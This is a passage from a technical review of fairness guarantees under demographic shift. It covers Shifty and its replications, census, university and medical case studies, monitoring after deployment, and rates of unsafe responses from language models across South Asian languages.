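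Suppose a model accepts everyone who scores at least 60 on an exam. There are 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 belong to a minority, and half of each group passes. Twenty minority applicants scored 55, and everyone else is more than 5 points from the pass mark. If scores may move by 0.1 points per applicant on average, the total change allowed is 100 points, exactly enough to lift those twenty to 60. The minority's acceptance rate then rises from 50% to 70%, which opens a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups. If the minority had 500 members, lifting the same twenty people would open a gap of only 4 percentage points. Ehyaei and colleagues derive a general condition for passing the audit and conclude from it that a small minority makes the audit much harder to pass.

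In one experiment, they drew 1,000 records from a dataset of applications for home-equity credit, trained a classifier, and compared the worst-case gap within a distance of 0.01 with the gap in the full dataset. They repeated this 10,000 times. The worst-case gap was usually larger, as it should be. Because the samples came from the full dataset, the experiment tested protection against sampling error, not against a later shift. Sampling error alone can be large. In another of their experiments, the fairness of a single fixed model varied widely between samples of 1,000 records.

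This audit would not help a clinic whose age mix changes. The evaluator also has to decide how much effort different changes take, for example whether changing an exam score by ten points takes more effort than changing income by a thousand dollars. Ehyaei and colleagues leave that choice to the user.

### Named groups or wider sets

The main objection to named groups is that they can hide the people a model serves worst. Li and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably list those people in advance, because their disadvantage often comes from a combination of attributes. In the warfarin data, prediction errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either attribute alone. A test that bounded only the proportions of age groups would average over these differences.

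Adding attributes makes it harder to hide a subgroup, but it also makes the test harder to pass. Suppose the clinic's attributes are so detailed that they separate the 28 patients with unsafe proposals from the other 972. With α = 0.4, the worst subpopulation has 400 patients and includes all 28, so the rate is 7%. With α = 0.028, it includes only those 28 and the rate is 100%. With attributes this detailed, the worst rate is the overall average divided by α, capped at 100%, so the test measures nothing beyond the average. Every program with an average of 2.8% gets the same result, even if one makes nearly all its unsafe proposals to elderly patients and another spreads them evenly.

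The warfarin models were not at that extreme, but they show the same difficulty. If a hospital's tolerance had been twice the average loss, all four models would probably have failed on the worst 5% of patients, which would not have helped the hospital choose between them. The failure could still be a serious warning, but to find out, the hospital would have to identify those patients and judge whether a population made up of them could ever arrive. Li and colleagues accept that testing subpopulations defined by every available attribute can be too conservative, and they reran the satellite test with region and year alone.

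Bounds on named groups are easier to check against a real population. A clinic can look up how many people over 65 live in the area it will serve, and a hospital knows how often its doctors order a test. There is no comparable record of the patients for whom a second model predicts large errors. A Hellinger distance of 0.1 or a movement of 0.01 in a space of scaled features is also hard to compare with anything a clinic or university records.

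An evaluator can use a wide search to find groups and a narrow one to judge the model. The wide search might show, for example, that the worst subpopulation consists mostly of patients over 65 with kidney disease. The evaluator can then define that group, use records from similar clinics to set bounds on its share, and run the group test. This test needs fresh records because the group was chosen for its high error, and the records used to choose it will tend to overstate that error.

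## Simulated shifts in census and university records

In 2022 Giguere and colleagues applied the worst-case test to models from six training algorithms, including their own. They measured how often each algorithm returned a model that broke a fairness limit, both in the population that supplied the training data and after its group proportions changed.

The experiments treated each of two datasets as a complete population. Each trial drew training records from it at random, ran every algorithm on them, and evaluated the models on the whole population. The experiments changed the mix by the reweighting described earlier, so within-group stability held by construction, and Shifty always received a correct description of the shift. If Shifty had returned unfair models too often, the cause would have been the algorithm, not a broken assumption.

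The price of this design is that the experiments contain no evidence about whether within-group stability holds in real populations.

### The records and the fairness limits

The UCI Adult dataset describes 48,842 people in the 1994 US census. Giguere and colleagues used the records of Black and white people to train models that predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared results by race while the proportions of men and women shifted. The university data describe 43,303 students in Brazil, and the models used entrance-exam scores to predict whether a student's grade point average was above 3.0. For these models, they compared results by sex while the proportions of racial groups shifted. Because the compared attribute differs from the shifting one in both datasets, a change of mix can widen the gaps between the compared groups.

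Giguere and colleagues ran a separate experiment for each of five fairness measures:

| Measure | Quantity compared between the two groups | Census limit | University limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Difference in rates of positive predictions | at most 0.05 | at most 0.10 |
| Disparate impact | Lower rate of positive predictions divided by the higher | at least 0.8 | at least 0.8 |
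| Equal opportunity | Difference in false-positive rates | at most 0.15 | at most 0.05 |
| Predictive equality | Difference in false-negative rates | at most 0.025 | at most 0.05 |
| Equalized odds | Sum of the differences in false-positive and false-negative rates | at most 0.20 | at most 0.10 |

Most researchers use the names "equal opportunity" and "predictive equality" the other way round. The limits are illustrative and not equally demanding. A model that meets the limits on both error rates also meets the limit on equalized odds, because 0.15 + 0.025 is less than 0.20 in the census data and 0.05 + 0.05 equals 0.10 in the university data. A perfectly accurate model would pass all three error-based measures, but it would fail disparate impact if the share of one race earning over $50,000 were less than 80% of the other's share.

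For every measure, δ was 0.05, so Shifty could return an unfair model in at most 5% of trials.

### The bounds

Giguere and colleagues gave Shifty the exact new population mix in one set of experiments (a known shift) and only bounds on each group's share in the other (an unknown shift). They anonymised the group labels.

| Group | Old share | New share in the known shift | Bounds in the unknown shift |
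|---|---|---|---|
| Census, sex 1 | 32.4% | 15.0% | 16.2% to 66.1% |
| Census, sex 2 | 67.6% | 85.0% | 33.8% to 83.8% |
| University, race 1 | 0.6% | 30.0% | 0.4% to 30.4% |
| University, race 2 | 87.1% | 60.0% | 61.0% to 90.9% |
| University, race 3 | 5.4% | 5.0% | 3.8% to 33.8% |
| University, race 4 | 6.7% | 4.8% | 4.7% to 34.7% |
| University, race 5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% to 30.1% |

The bounds come from the replacement formula described earlier, whose factor λ controls their width. The university bounds match the stated factor of 0.3. For the census data, the text gives a factor of 0.25, which would let sex 1 range from 24.3% to 49.3%. The bounds in the table are twice as wide and match a factor of 0.5, so it is unclear which range the census experiments used.

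The known shifts also lie slightly outside these bounds. Sex 1 falls to 15.0%, below its lower limit of 16.2%, and race 2 falls to 60.0%, below its lower limit of 61.0%. A guarantee for every mix within the bounds would therefore not cover the known shift in either dataset.

### A new worst mix for every model

In the unknown-shift experiments, Giguere and colleagues evaluated each trained model at its own worst-case mix.

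A made-up example using the printed census bounds shows why a single difficult population would not have been enough. Suppose sex 1 is women, and 15% of women and 7% of men are Black. Model J predicts a high income for 29% of men and 5% of women, whatever their race. Model K predicts one for 20% of men of either race, 15% of white women and 9% of Black women. The rates of high-income predictions for Black and white people may differ by at most 5 percentage points.

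| Women's share of the population | Racial gap, model J | Racial gap, model K |
|---|---|---|
| 16.2% (lower limit) | 3.4 points | 2.5 points |
| 32.4% (old share) | 4.8 points | 4.1 points |
| 42% | 5.04 points | 4.7 points |
| 66.1% (upper limit) | 4.0 points | 5.7 points |

Both models pass in the old population. Model J fails when women make up about 42% of the population but passes at both ends of the range. Its gap comes entirely from the larger proportion of women among Black people, and the difference in this proportion between the races is greatest in the middle of the range. Model K fails at the upper limit, where its low rate for Black women affects the result most. An evaluator who tested both models only at 42%, or only at 66.1%, would miss one of the failures.

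In the unknown-shift experiments, Giguere and colleagues measured each model's accuracy at the mix where that model was least fair. Two models could therefore be evaluated on different populations, which makes their accuracies harder to compare. Suppose two models are each 90% accurate for women and 80% accurate for men. If one is least fair at the lower limit on the proportion of women and the other at the upper limit, their accuracies after the shift are 81.6% and 86.6%, a five-point difference due entirely to the populations.

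### Failure rates before and after the shift

The algorithms compared with Shifty were designed for different purposes. The Seldonian algorithm and a "quasi-Seldonian" version, which relies on approximations such as the t-test, offer a guarantee only for the old population. The Fairlearn toolkit and the Fairness Constraints algorithm also train for fairness without allowing for a later shift. RFLearn, which Du and Wu published in 2021, is designed for fairness when people's features change but the relation between features and outcomes does not.

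The failure rate is the share of trials in which an algorithm returned an unfair model. Giguere and colleagues report that Shifty's failure rate never rose above 5% after the shift, for any measure in either dataset, whether it was given the new mix or only the bounds. The Seldonian algorithms met the limits in the old population but often broke them after the shift. A model could pass their test with a gap just under the limit, and a small change in the population could then push the gap above it.

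Three of the competitors, Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and RFLearn, returned unfair models in every trial on the census data under disparate impact, both before and after the shift. These failures are not evidence of the effect of demographic shift, since the models were already unfair without it. Giguere and colleagues also note that neither Fairlearn nor Fairness Constraints was built to enforce disparate impact.

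RFLearn and Fairness Constraints also failed every time under demographic parity in the known-shift census experiment. Fairness Constraints was not designed for that measure either. Although RFLearn failed every time, it missed the limit by less than two percentage points on average. Its average g after the shift was 0.0175 and the limit was 0.05, so its average racial gap was about 6.75 percentage points.

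The competitors did better in some other experiments. Fairlearn was consistently fair under equal opportunity in the known-shift census experiment. In the known-shift university experiment, Fairlearn and RFLearn had failure rates close to 5% for the other four measures, though the rates were often above 5% after the shift. When Giguere and colleagues searched all the mixes within the bounds, they could make the competitors' models unfair in almost every experiment.

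Giguere and colleagues describe 25 trials for each known-shift experiment, with training sets of different sizes. If each plotted failure rate comes from 25 trials, a rate of 5% or less means at most one failure. An algorithm with a true failure rate of 10% would do that well 27% of the time, so a single plotted rate is weak evidence for Shifty's guarantee.

The results are stronger evidence together than separately. In the known-shift experiments, Shifty usually returned a model in seven of the ten combinations of dataset and measure. If its true failure rate had been 10% in all seven, and the seven were independent, the chance of at most one failure in each would be about one in ten thousand.

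### When Shifty returned no model

Shifty can return "No Solution Found" instead of a model, and Giguere and colleagues count that result as fair. An algorithm that never returned a model would therefore have a failure rate of zero, so the failure rate has to be read together with how often the algorithm returned a model. If an algorithm returned a model in only 10% of trials, half of those models could be unfair and its failure rate would still be only 5%.

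With a known shift, Shifty needed slightly more training data than the standard Seldonian algorithms to return a model consistently on the census data. On the university data, it tended to return no model for equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive equality, and every competitor exceeded the 5% failure rate for these measures. With an unknown shift, Shifty returned no model more often in every experiment.

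Giguere and colleagues attribute the university result to strict limits. The limits were strict partly because few records came from the groups that grew. Records were drawn with replacement, and the largest training sets in the plots have about 60,000 records, more than the university dataset contains. Shifty used half of these records to choose a model and half for the fairness test. In the known shift, race 1 grew from 0.6% to 30%, so each of its records counted about 50 times in an overall rate. By the effective sample size formula, the 30,000 test records were equivalent to only about 1,900 equally weighted records.

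Suppose that half the students of each race are women, that half of each sex have a grade point average of at least 3.0, and that a model's false-positive rate is 30% for both sexes. Each rate is then estimated from the equivalent of about 480 records, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Combining the two rates by the method described earlier typically gives an upper confidence bound of about 9 points on the gap between them. The model would therefore usually fail a test with a limit of 5 points, even though its true gap is zero.

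Demographic parity uses every student's record, including those of students who reach 3.0, and its limit was a 10-point gap between the sexes. If the model gives positive predictions to 30% of each sex, the bound on that gap is about 7 points, and the model would usually pass. When Shifty has only bounds on the group proportions, however, it must also allow for race 5 growing from 0.2% to 30.1%. This raises the bound on the gap to about 11 points, so the model would usually fail even though it has no gap.

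The way Shifty chooses a candidate probably made this worse. It searches for the model with the lowest sum of two numbers: the estimated error rate, and the amount by which the upper confidence bound on g exceeds zero. Missing the fairness limit by five points therefore counts the same as five extra points of error. Suppose a model has an error rate of 30% and a bound 0.05 above zero, so its total is 0.35. A model that predicts success for everyone has no gap between the sexes, but if it is wrong about 45% of students, its total is 0.45. Shifty would choose the more accurate model, which would then probably fail the fairness test. Shifty can thus return "No Solution Found" even when a fair model exists.

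The published formula for the error rate also takes the lowest value over all mixes in Q, although the text calls it the worst case. This could affect which candidate Shifty chooses, but not the guarantee, which depends only on the fairness test.

### Two replications and the cost in accuracy

Giguere and colleagues write in their introduction that Shifty's models lose no accuracy, given enough training data, but in their results for the known shift they report a minor loss compared with algorithms that offer no fairness guarantee. With an unknown shift, some of Shifty's models were much more accurate than the competitors', especially under equalized odds on the census data. They attribute this to Shifty choosing a model by its estimated accuracy after deployment, but the different worst-case mixes may also have contributed.

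Two teams repeated the experiments in 2023. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, ran the original code with small changes, using the same datasets and fairness definitions. The runs took 80 hours of computing. Their results were close to the originals and supported the fairness guarantee, but they could not verify that Shifty loses no accuracy.

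The comparison of accuracy had a basic weakness because, as Buchner and colleagues point out, Shifty and its competitors used different kinds of classifiers and different training methods. Either difference could raise or lower accuracy, regardless of the fairness guarantee's effect. The original code trained Shifty's models only with CMA-ES, a method that tries many settings of a model's parameters and moves towards those that score best. It doesn't need to calculate how the score responds to each parameter, but it requires more time, computing power and data than methods that do.

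Buchner and colleagues also found that some settings in the code differed from those in the original paper, so they could not always tell which to use. They wrote to the paper's first author but had received no reply when they published. Giguere and colleagues had reported their results only as figures, which made exact comparisons difficult. Buchner and colleagues released their raw results.

They added an optimisation method and varied the width of the bounds on group proportions. For a given model and set of test records, widening these bounds can raise the largest upper confidence bound but never lower it. The effect depends on which population mix the model performs worst on. In the invented census example, model J's worst gap is the same with a factor of 0.25 as with 0.5, because both ranges include the mix with 42% women. Model K's worst gap grows from 5.1 to 5.7 points.

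The other replication is *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of "Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift"*, by Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023). They repeated the original experiments and added a neural network and a diabetes dataset, using disparate impact and demographic parity as fairness measures. They report that Shifty never returned an unfair model. This extends the evidence to another kind of model and another population, but they too simulated the shifts, so within-group stability again held by construction.

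They found an accuracy loss of about 3% compared with the other fairness algorithms, which they took as strong support for the claim that the loss is minor. Buchner and colleagues had tested the stronger claim that there is no loss. The two replications therefore disagree less than their verdicts suggest, since a 3% loss is minor but not zero.

Later comparisons differ on how much accuracy Shifty loses. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) combined Shifty with FairBatch, an existing method for fair training, and gave Shifty the exact test distribution. In four comparisons, adding Shifty lowered the unfairness score by between 13% and 50%, while the effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of half a point to a gain of 1.7 points. The paper's own method, which adjusts the training data before training a new model, achieved lower unfairness than Shifty with similar or higher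 accuracy. Taturyan and colleagues found in 2026 that Shifty achieved low unfairness but with a large loss of accuracy.

Agafonov and colleagues did not find enough evidence that Shifty stops returning "No Solution Found" as the training set grows. More records narrow the confidence bound, so a candidate that is strictly within tolerance at every mix will eventually pass. In the earlier calculation for equal opportunity in the university data, the model with no gap had a bound of about 9 points. Reducing it to the 5-point limit would take about 3.5 times as many records, roughly 210,000. But if Shifty keeps choosing a more accurate candidate whose true gap exceeds the limit at some mix in Q, more records will only make its failure more certain.

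## Comparison with real differences between populations

Unlike the simulated shifts, records from two real populations can show whether within-group stability holds. If the populations differ only in group proportions, a fixed model will have the same positive prediction rate and error rate for each group in both populations. Comparisons across US states, hospital units and countries have often found that these rates differ.

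### Racial composition across US states

Taturyan and colleagues ran both simulated and real comparisons. For the simulations, they used the Adult census data and COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. They reweighted the test records to vary one group's share from 0% to 100% and recorded how each model's overall rate of positive predictions changed.

Their own method, STABLE, trains 30 models on records reweighted to different group shares, then mixes them so that the overall rate stays near a chosen target whatever the shares are. In the simulations, the rate of an ordinary model with no fairness constraint changed greatly as the shares changed. The rates of models trained with a Fairlearn constraint or adjusted after training (post-processing) sometimes varied less, but even then they were far from the target. STABLE stayed closest to the target in every setting, although on Adult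 it lost more accuracy than the other methods when the limit on the gap in positive predictions was strict.

For the real comparison, they trained models to predict high incomes from the records of 80,000 Californians in the 2018 American Community Survey, a US census survey. They tested the models on 11 other states, where between 68% and 95% of residents were white. Where a method needed a fairness tolerance, they set it at 0.01. These are the averages over five training runs, with rates and gaps written as fractions:

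| Method | Gap between white and other residents | Slope of the overall rate across states | Distance from target in the worst state | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.122 | 0.041 | 0.032 | 75.1% |
| Fairlearn constraint | 0.079 | 0.146 | 0.055 | 76.0% |
| Post-processing | 0.040 | 0.217 | 0.069 | 75.3% |
| STABLE | 0.052 | 0.067 | 0.015 | 76.4% |
| STABLE with a worst-case objective | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.036 | 75.8% |
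| Shifty | 0.006 | 0.042 | 0.403 | 65.1% |

If the states differed only in their shares of white residents, the first two columns would match, because the slope of the overall rate equals the gap between the groups. For most methods, they differ widely. The post-processed model's gap of 0.040 implies that its overall rate changes by about 1 percentage point between a state that is 68% white and one that is 95% white, but the fitted line changes by nearly 6 points. For the unconstrained model, the gap implies a change of about 3 points, but the line changes by only 1.

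The simulations were therefore misleading about which models are sensitive to racial composition. The unconstrained model drifted most in the simulations but had one of the flattest lines across the real states. The Fairlearn and post-processed models had steeper lines, and their rates fell below the target in states with more white residents.

The gaps also suggest that people within the same group differ between states. If only the shares had differed, the Fairlearn model's gap should have stayed close to the 0.01 tolerance used to train it in California, but it averaged 0.079 in the other states. One likely reason is that "other residents" combines several races in proportions that vary by state. An evaluator could account for that variation by dividing T more finely, but this would not account for differences in jobs or wages within a race.

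Taturyan and colleagues say STABLE's line is not completely flat because the shift between states "doesn't exactly follow" the one in their theory. The other rows suggest that the real shift differs from the theoretical one by more than this wording implies. A weaker assumption, that high earners of each race have the same features in every state even if their number changes, also fails. If it held, the slope for the true-positive rate would equal the gap, but in a separate set of models trained to equalise that rate, the Fairlearn model had a gap of 0.036 and a slope of 0.124.

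Taturyan and colleagues' figures for Shifty exclude the runs in which it returned "No Solution Found", which were up to five of the ten runs at a given tolerance on Adult and COMPAS, and one of 60 on the state data. Giguere and colleagues had counted such runs as fair. Excluding them hides how often a developer would be left without a model.

In the remaining runs, Shifty's accuracy was close to 50% on COMPAS and up to 30 points below the unconstrained model's on Adult. Its gap across the real states was tiny, but in the worst state its overall rate was 40 points from the target. These figures are consistent with a model that gives almost everyone the same prediction. Such a model has almost no gap in any population, whether or not within-group stability holds.

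### How much a gap can grow

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much a gap between groups can grow if the changes within each group have a known limit.

Suppose first that only outcome rates change, by at most B₁ in one group and B₂ in the other. For the gap in acceptance rates they prove that

new gap ≤ old gap + B₁ |TPR₁ − FPR₁| + B₂ |TPR₂ − FPR₂|,

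where TPR − FPR, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, is again how strongly a group's acceptance rate responds to a change in its outcome rate. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups, a limit of 5 points on each outcome rate allows the gap to grow by 6 points. The gap grows that much only if outcomes improve in one group and worsen in the other. If both outcome rates rise by 5 points, the gap doesn't change, so the bound can be much too cautious.

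Another bound covers changes in people's features. Each combination of features in a group has a ratio of new frequency to old frequency. Let V be the variance of this ratio across the group's old members. If the model accepts a share β of the group, the acceptance rate can change by at most √(β(1 − β)V). For example, if a model accepts half of a group, and the accepted half becomes 20% more common while the other half becomes 20% less common, V is 0.04. The acceptance rate rises from 50% to 60%, the largest change the bound allows. The bound on the gap between groups adds this term for each group.

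Chen and colleagues compared both bounds with about 1.6 million census records from all 50 states between 2014 and 2018. Their models predicted who earned more than $50,000, and the gap was between men and women. They first used a statistical test to score how much each variable had shifted. Between states, race had the highest score, at 0.255. Hours worked and sex each scored about 0.036, class of worker scored 0.027, and income scored 0.0001. Between years in the same state, income scored highest, at 0.1, and every other variable scored below 0.01.

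The comparison between states partly favors the worst-case test, because racial composition changes most and an evaluator can bound it. But differences in working hours or type of employment within a race would still violate within-group stability. The comparison between years is less favorable, because the outcome shifted while the groups and their features hardly changed. Rising wages would have this effect, because the threshold stayed at $50,000. Bounds on the shares of men and women cannot capture such a change.

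For models trained on 2014 data and reused in 2018, the bound based on outcome rates was higher than the actual growth in the acceptance gap, but of the same order of magnitude. For models moved between states, the bound based on features was useful only at some decision thresholds. Neither bound's assumption held exactly in the census data. Chen and colleagues also say that an evaluator can't add the two bounds when both features and outcomes change, because the result also depends on the distributions in between.

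*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation* (2024) focuses more on changes in how features relate to outcomes. It argues that such changes are common in tabular data because tables omit variables that affect the outcome, and it studies 7,650 real geographic shifts in census data.

### Medical models in new settings

When Schrouff and colleagues applied a skin-condition model from the US to patients in Colombia, the patients' ages, the rates of disease within age groups and the photographs all differed. Their intensive-care study shows that several such differences can also occur together within one hospital system. They trained a model to predict which patients would stay longer than three days, using 17,641 patients from general units at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, and tested it on 10,442 patients from the center's cardiac units.

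The cardiac patients were older, and 65% of them were men, compared with 50% in the general units. An evaluator could have set bounds on both differences. But even among patients of the same age and sex, the frequency of five other illnesses, including diseases of the blood vessels, differed between the two groups. So did the treatments given to patients with the same illnesses. Schrouff and colleagues suggest that the reason for admission, which was not an input to the model, influenced all of these variables. The accuracy gap between men and women grew from 1% to 2.7%.

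In the general units, the model's largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7%, and adjusting its predictions to satisfy equalized odds reduced the gap to 0.8%. When the adjusted model was moved to the cardiac units, the gap was 11.4%, larger than before the adjustment. The adjustment relied on patterns in the general units that did not hold in the cardiac ones.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* tested many models at institutions that had supplied no training data. If nothing changed within the groups, each model's fairness gap would be the same at the training institutions and the new ones, and the two gaps would be almost perfectly correlated across models. The correlation was 0.98 for one condition compared across age groups. But of the 16 combinations of condition and patient attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive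 one below 0.5. In those eight combinations, a model that was fairer than others at the training institutions was often no fairer at the new ones. Overall performance, by contrast, was highly correlated between the training and new institutions.

Differences in outcome rates can matter as much as differences in images. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* took models that predict prolonged opioid use and tested them on patients of the US Veterans Health Administration, where such use was more common. The models were less accurate on these patients, and the disparities between subgroups grew. Some disparities remained after retraining.

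A forecast can still be accurate in a new hospital. The sepsis test described earlier predicted the loss of accuracy at a second hospital well, but its evaluators had identified what differed between the two hospitals.

### How a passing model can exceed its tolerance

The skin-condition model's accuracy differed between age groups by about 1 point in the United States. With a tolerance of 2 points, the model would have passed a worst-case test over every age mix in Q, including Colombia's, but the actual gap in Colombia was nearly 13 points.

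For an overall rate, the effect depends on how much of the population is in the groups that change. Write rₜ for group t's old rate of unsafe behaviour and dₜ for the amount by which it has risen. The true rate under a mix q is

Σₜ qₜ(rₜ + dₜ) = Σₜ qₜrₜ + Σₜ qₜdₜ.

The worst-case test bounds only the first sum. In the insulin example, the bound was 4.15%, reached when 25% of patients were 65 or over. This is 0.85 percentage points below the clinic's tolerance of 5%. At that mix, the model stays within tolerance as long as the unsafe rate among the oldest patients rises by no more than 3.4 percentage points and the rates in the other two age bands don't change.

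Suppose one in six of the clinic's patients over 65 is over 85, and the software makes unsafe proposals for 30% of the patients over 85 and 6% of the others in the band. The band's average is then 10%, as before. If a nursing home opens nearby, people over 85 might become three eighths of the band, which would raise its average to 15%. At the worst-case mix, the overall rate would then be 5.4%. The model that passed would now exceed its tolerance, even though every age band's share is within its bounds.

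In this case the clinic could fix the test by making people over 85 a separate group. Splitting the groups further would not help if doctors changed how they prescribed insulin, because that could raise the unsafe rate at every age. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* points out that outcome rates within groups and the groups' proportions can change at the same time.

The evaluator can allow for some change by replacing each group's rate with the highest rate considered plausible, then filling the shares as usual. For example, if records from other clinics showed unsafe rates of up to 13% among patients over 65, and the other bands' rates were stable, the worst case would be 4.9%, still just within tolerance. Data from several sites are therefore very valuable. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024), which examines how well experimental results carry over between places, uses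 680 studies from 65 sites to compare estimates adjusted for each site's population with what researchers found there. The sites measured outcomes in the same way, so any difference that remains after the adjustment is easier to interpret.

Changes within groups can also lower a rate, so a model that fails the test might be safe in the real population. The flat line of the unconstrained income model shows changes within groups offsetting part of the effect of composition.

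### Predicted and actual changes for medical images

Sometimes an evaluator has no labelled records from a group, and so nothing to reweight. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) generate the missing cases. They train a generative model on medical images together with attributes such as the patient's recorded sex and the type of scanner. The model then alters a real image to look as it might have if the patient were of the other sex, while keeping most of the patient's anatomy. The altered image keeps its original diagnosis, so the evaluator can check whether a classifier still predicts that diagnosis.

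Stammel and colleagues tested this on classifiers that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Each classifier was trained on patients of one recorded sex and tested on patients of the other, so the share of the second sex went from 0% to 100%, with no intermediate shares tested. They matched the two sets of patients by age group and pneumonia prevalence, and compared the predicted change in average precision with the actual change. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a classifier ranks patients with pneumonia above those without it.

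| Shift | Average error of the generated images | Lowest average error of five simple image changes |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded sex, "Male" test | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Recorded sex, "Female" test | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Scanner, "IDC" test | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Scanner, "Philips" test | 0.017 | 0.041 |

The simple changes were adjustments such as higher contrast or blurring, which evaluators often use to test robustness. For the change of sex, the generated images correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall for 15 of the 18 classifiers (83%). The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.85, compared with about 0.47 for the best of the simple changes. For a change of scanner, the predicted direction was right every time and the correlation was 0.93.

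These figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting an exact loss. Performance changed less with sex than with scanner, and an error of 0.013 can be large compared with a small change. The 18 classifiers also shared three architectures and the same test images, so they are not 18 independent trials. In a separate experiment on breast density in mammograms, the predicted direction was right in 96% of cases, but the losses estimated from generated images were too small, especially for one scanner.

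The method still needs images from the new group to train the generative model, but it saves the work of diagnosing them. The experiment did not test a classifier moved between hospitals with different patients and diseases. The matching deliberately removed differences in age and in the frequency of pneumonia, which could be present in a real move.

### Monitoring after deployment

Once a model is in use, its operator can check the bounds by counting how many people come from each group, without knowing any outcomes. Suppose the insulin clinic set an upper limit of 25% for patients over 65, and they make up 120 of the 400 patients it sees in a month. Their share is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25.5% to 34.5%, so the population is probably outside the bounds. If the clinic had seen 30 patients over 65 out of 100, the interval would run from 21% to 39%, and the clinic could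 not tell whether the population was outside the bounds.

Errors in the records can make the count wrong. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) distinguish changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares its data. In one of their illustrations, many users' ages are missing and the software fills in 33 for each. At the clinic, such a fault would make it look as if older patients had left. An operator should therefore check how many ages are missing before concluding that the age mix has changed.

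Faulty data can also make reweighting misleading. Leest and colleagues studied a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel, and measured its performance by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. When they increased the proportion of less active users, reweighting old records to match the new ones estimated the score with an average error of 0.01. When they instead set the recorded activity of half of the users to zero, the error was 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming that nothing had changed. Reweighting treated active users whose recorded activity had been set to zero as inactive and likely to leave.

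Their solution is to reproduce the known fault in the old records and base the weights on variables the fault did not affect. In tests on the same cancellation data with missing values, this method estimated accuracy with an average error of 3.0 points, compared with 4.9 for ordinary reweighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. The method still depends on people with the same values of those variables behaving as before. If those variables only record group membership, this is the same assumption as within-group stability.

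An operator can test part of the assumption of within-group stability without outcomes. If the assumption holds, a fixed model's predictions have the same distribution inside each group as before. If the insulin software proposed a high dose for 40% of patients over 65 during testing and now does so for 55%, and chance cannot explain the difference, something has changed within the group. *ShapShift* (2026) can help locate the cause by attributing a change in a model's average prediction to changes in how common particular subgroups are. The paper applies this method to 250 differences between pairs of states and years in census data.

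The worst-case calculation cannot account for a group that was missing from the test data, because it has no rate for that group. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes a detector that measures changes in how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. Its signal grew stronger as the share of previously unseen social groups rose. Very simple models, such as decision trees with one or two levels, showed no effect.

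All of these checks can miss a change in outcomes that occurs while features stay the same. In a twelve-week example, Leest and colleagues added five data faults to the streaming records and estimated performance each week. Their method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of users who cancelled nearly doubled from the week before. The drop also occurred without the added faults, and its cause is unknown. The true outcomes took 37 days to arrive, so an operator relying on them would have learned of the drop only after the twelve weeks had ended.

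The clinic could shorten such a delay by having doctors promptly review a random sample of proposals from each age band. Suppose they review 200 proposals for patients over 65 and find that 30 (15%) are unsafe. The true rate may not have changed, because the original 10% came from only 100 patients and the true figure could already have been 15%. But if the clinic reruns the test with the new rate, the worst case is 5.4%, above the 5% tolerance.

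## Language models: unsafe responses by user group and language

To run the worst-case test on a language model, an evaluator needs the rate of unsafe responses for each user group and bounds on each group's share of requests. The evaluator then finds the worst mix with the filling method from the clinic example. The shares must be of requests rather than people, because someone who sends fifty messages a day has fifty times as many chances of getting an unsafe response as someone who sends one.

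No published study appears to have tested a language model against the worst mix of users within stated bounds. The closest is *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, which changed the mix of easy and hard science questions rather than the mix of users. *Not Safe for All* (2026) shifts weight towards the groups with the highest loss, and its groups include English dialects. However, it uses this weighting to train a filter for text-to-image prompts, and it sets no bounds on the weights.

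Other studies measure rates that an evaluator could put into the test, but they do not all mean the same thing by a group.

### Three meanings of "group"

Researchers classify requests by who is asking, what language they use, or whom the requested text is about. A pensioner's request in Bengali for a joke about disabled people could count towards elderly users, Bengali or disability, depending on the study. The rates of unsafe responses are not interchangeable across these classifications, because a model might respond safely to most requests from elderly people and still write insults about them when asked.

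Language is easier to use in the test than the group a user belongs to or the group a request is about, because operators have better evidence for the bounds on its proportions. An operator can detect the language of nearly every request, but it seldom knows a user's age, race or income, and it would have to run a classifier over the text to learn which group a request is about.

In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026), Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues show a model a prompt together with a demographic profile, such as a female college student of Asian ethnicity, and ask it how unsafe the prompt is. The model never answers the prompt, so the study does not measure how often responses are unsafe.

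### Rates by language

In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages. Native speakers translated 500 English prompts into each language, and GPT-4o labelled the 60,000 responses as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. It labelled 18.7% of them unsafe. The rate ranged from 1.0% for Grok-3 to 49.5% for Qwen1.5-7B, a small, older model. These averages depend on the choice of prompts, a quarter of which were harmless control questions. If none of those led to an unsafe response, the rate on the remaining prompts was about 25%.

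Pattnayak and Chowdhuri chart their results by language but do not report the unsafe rates. They found that safe responses were most common in Hindi and Marathi, while refusals and ambiguous responses were more common in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi. The worst-case test needs the unsafe rate for each language, which can't be inferred from the share of responses labelled "safe" because a refusal lowers that share without being unsafe.

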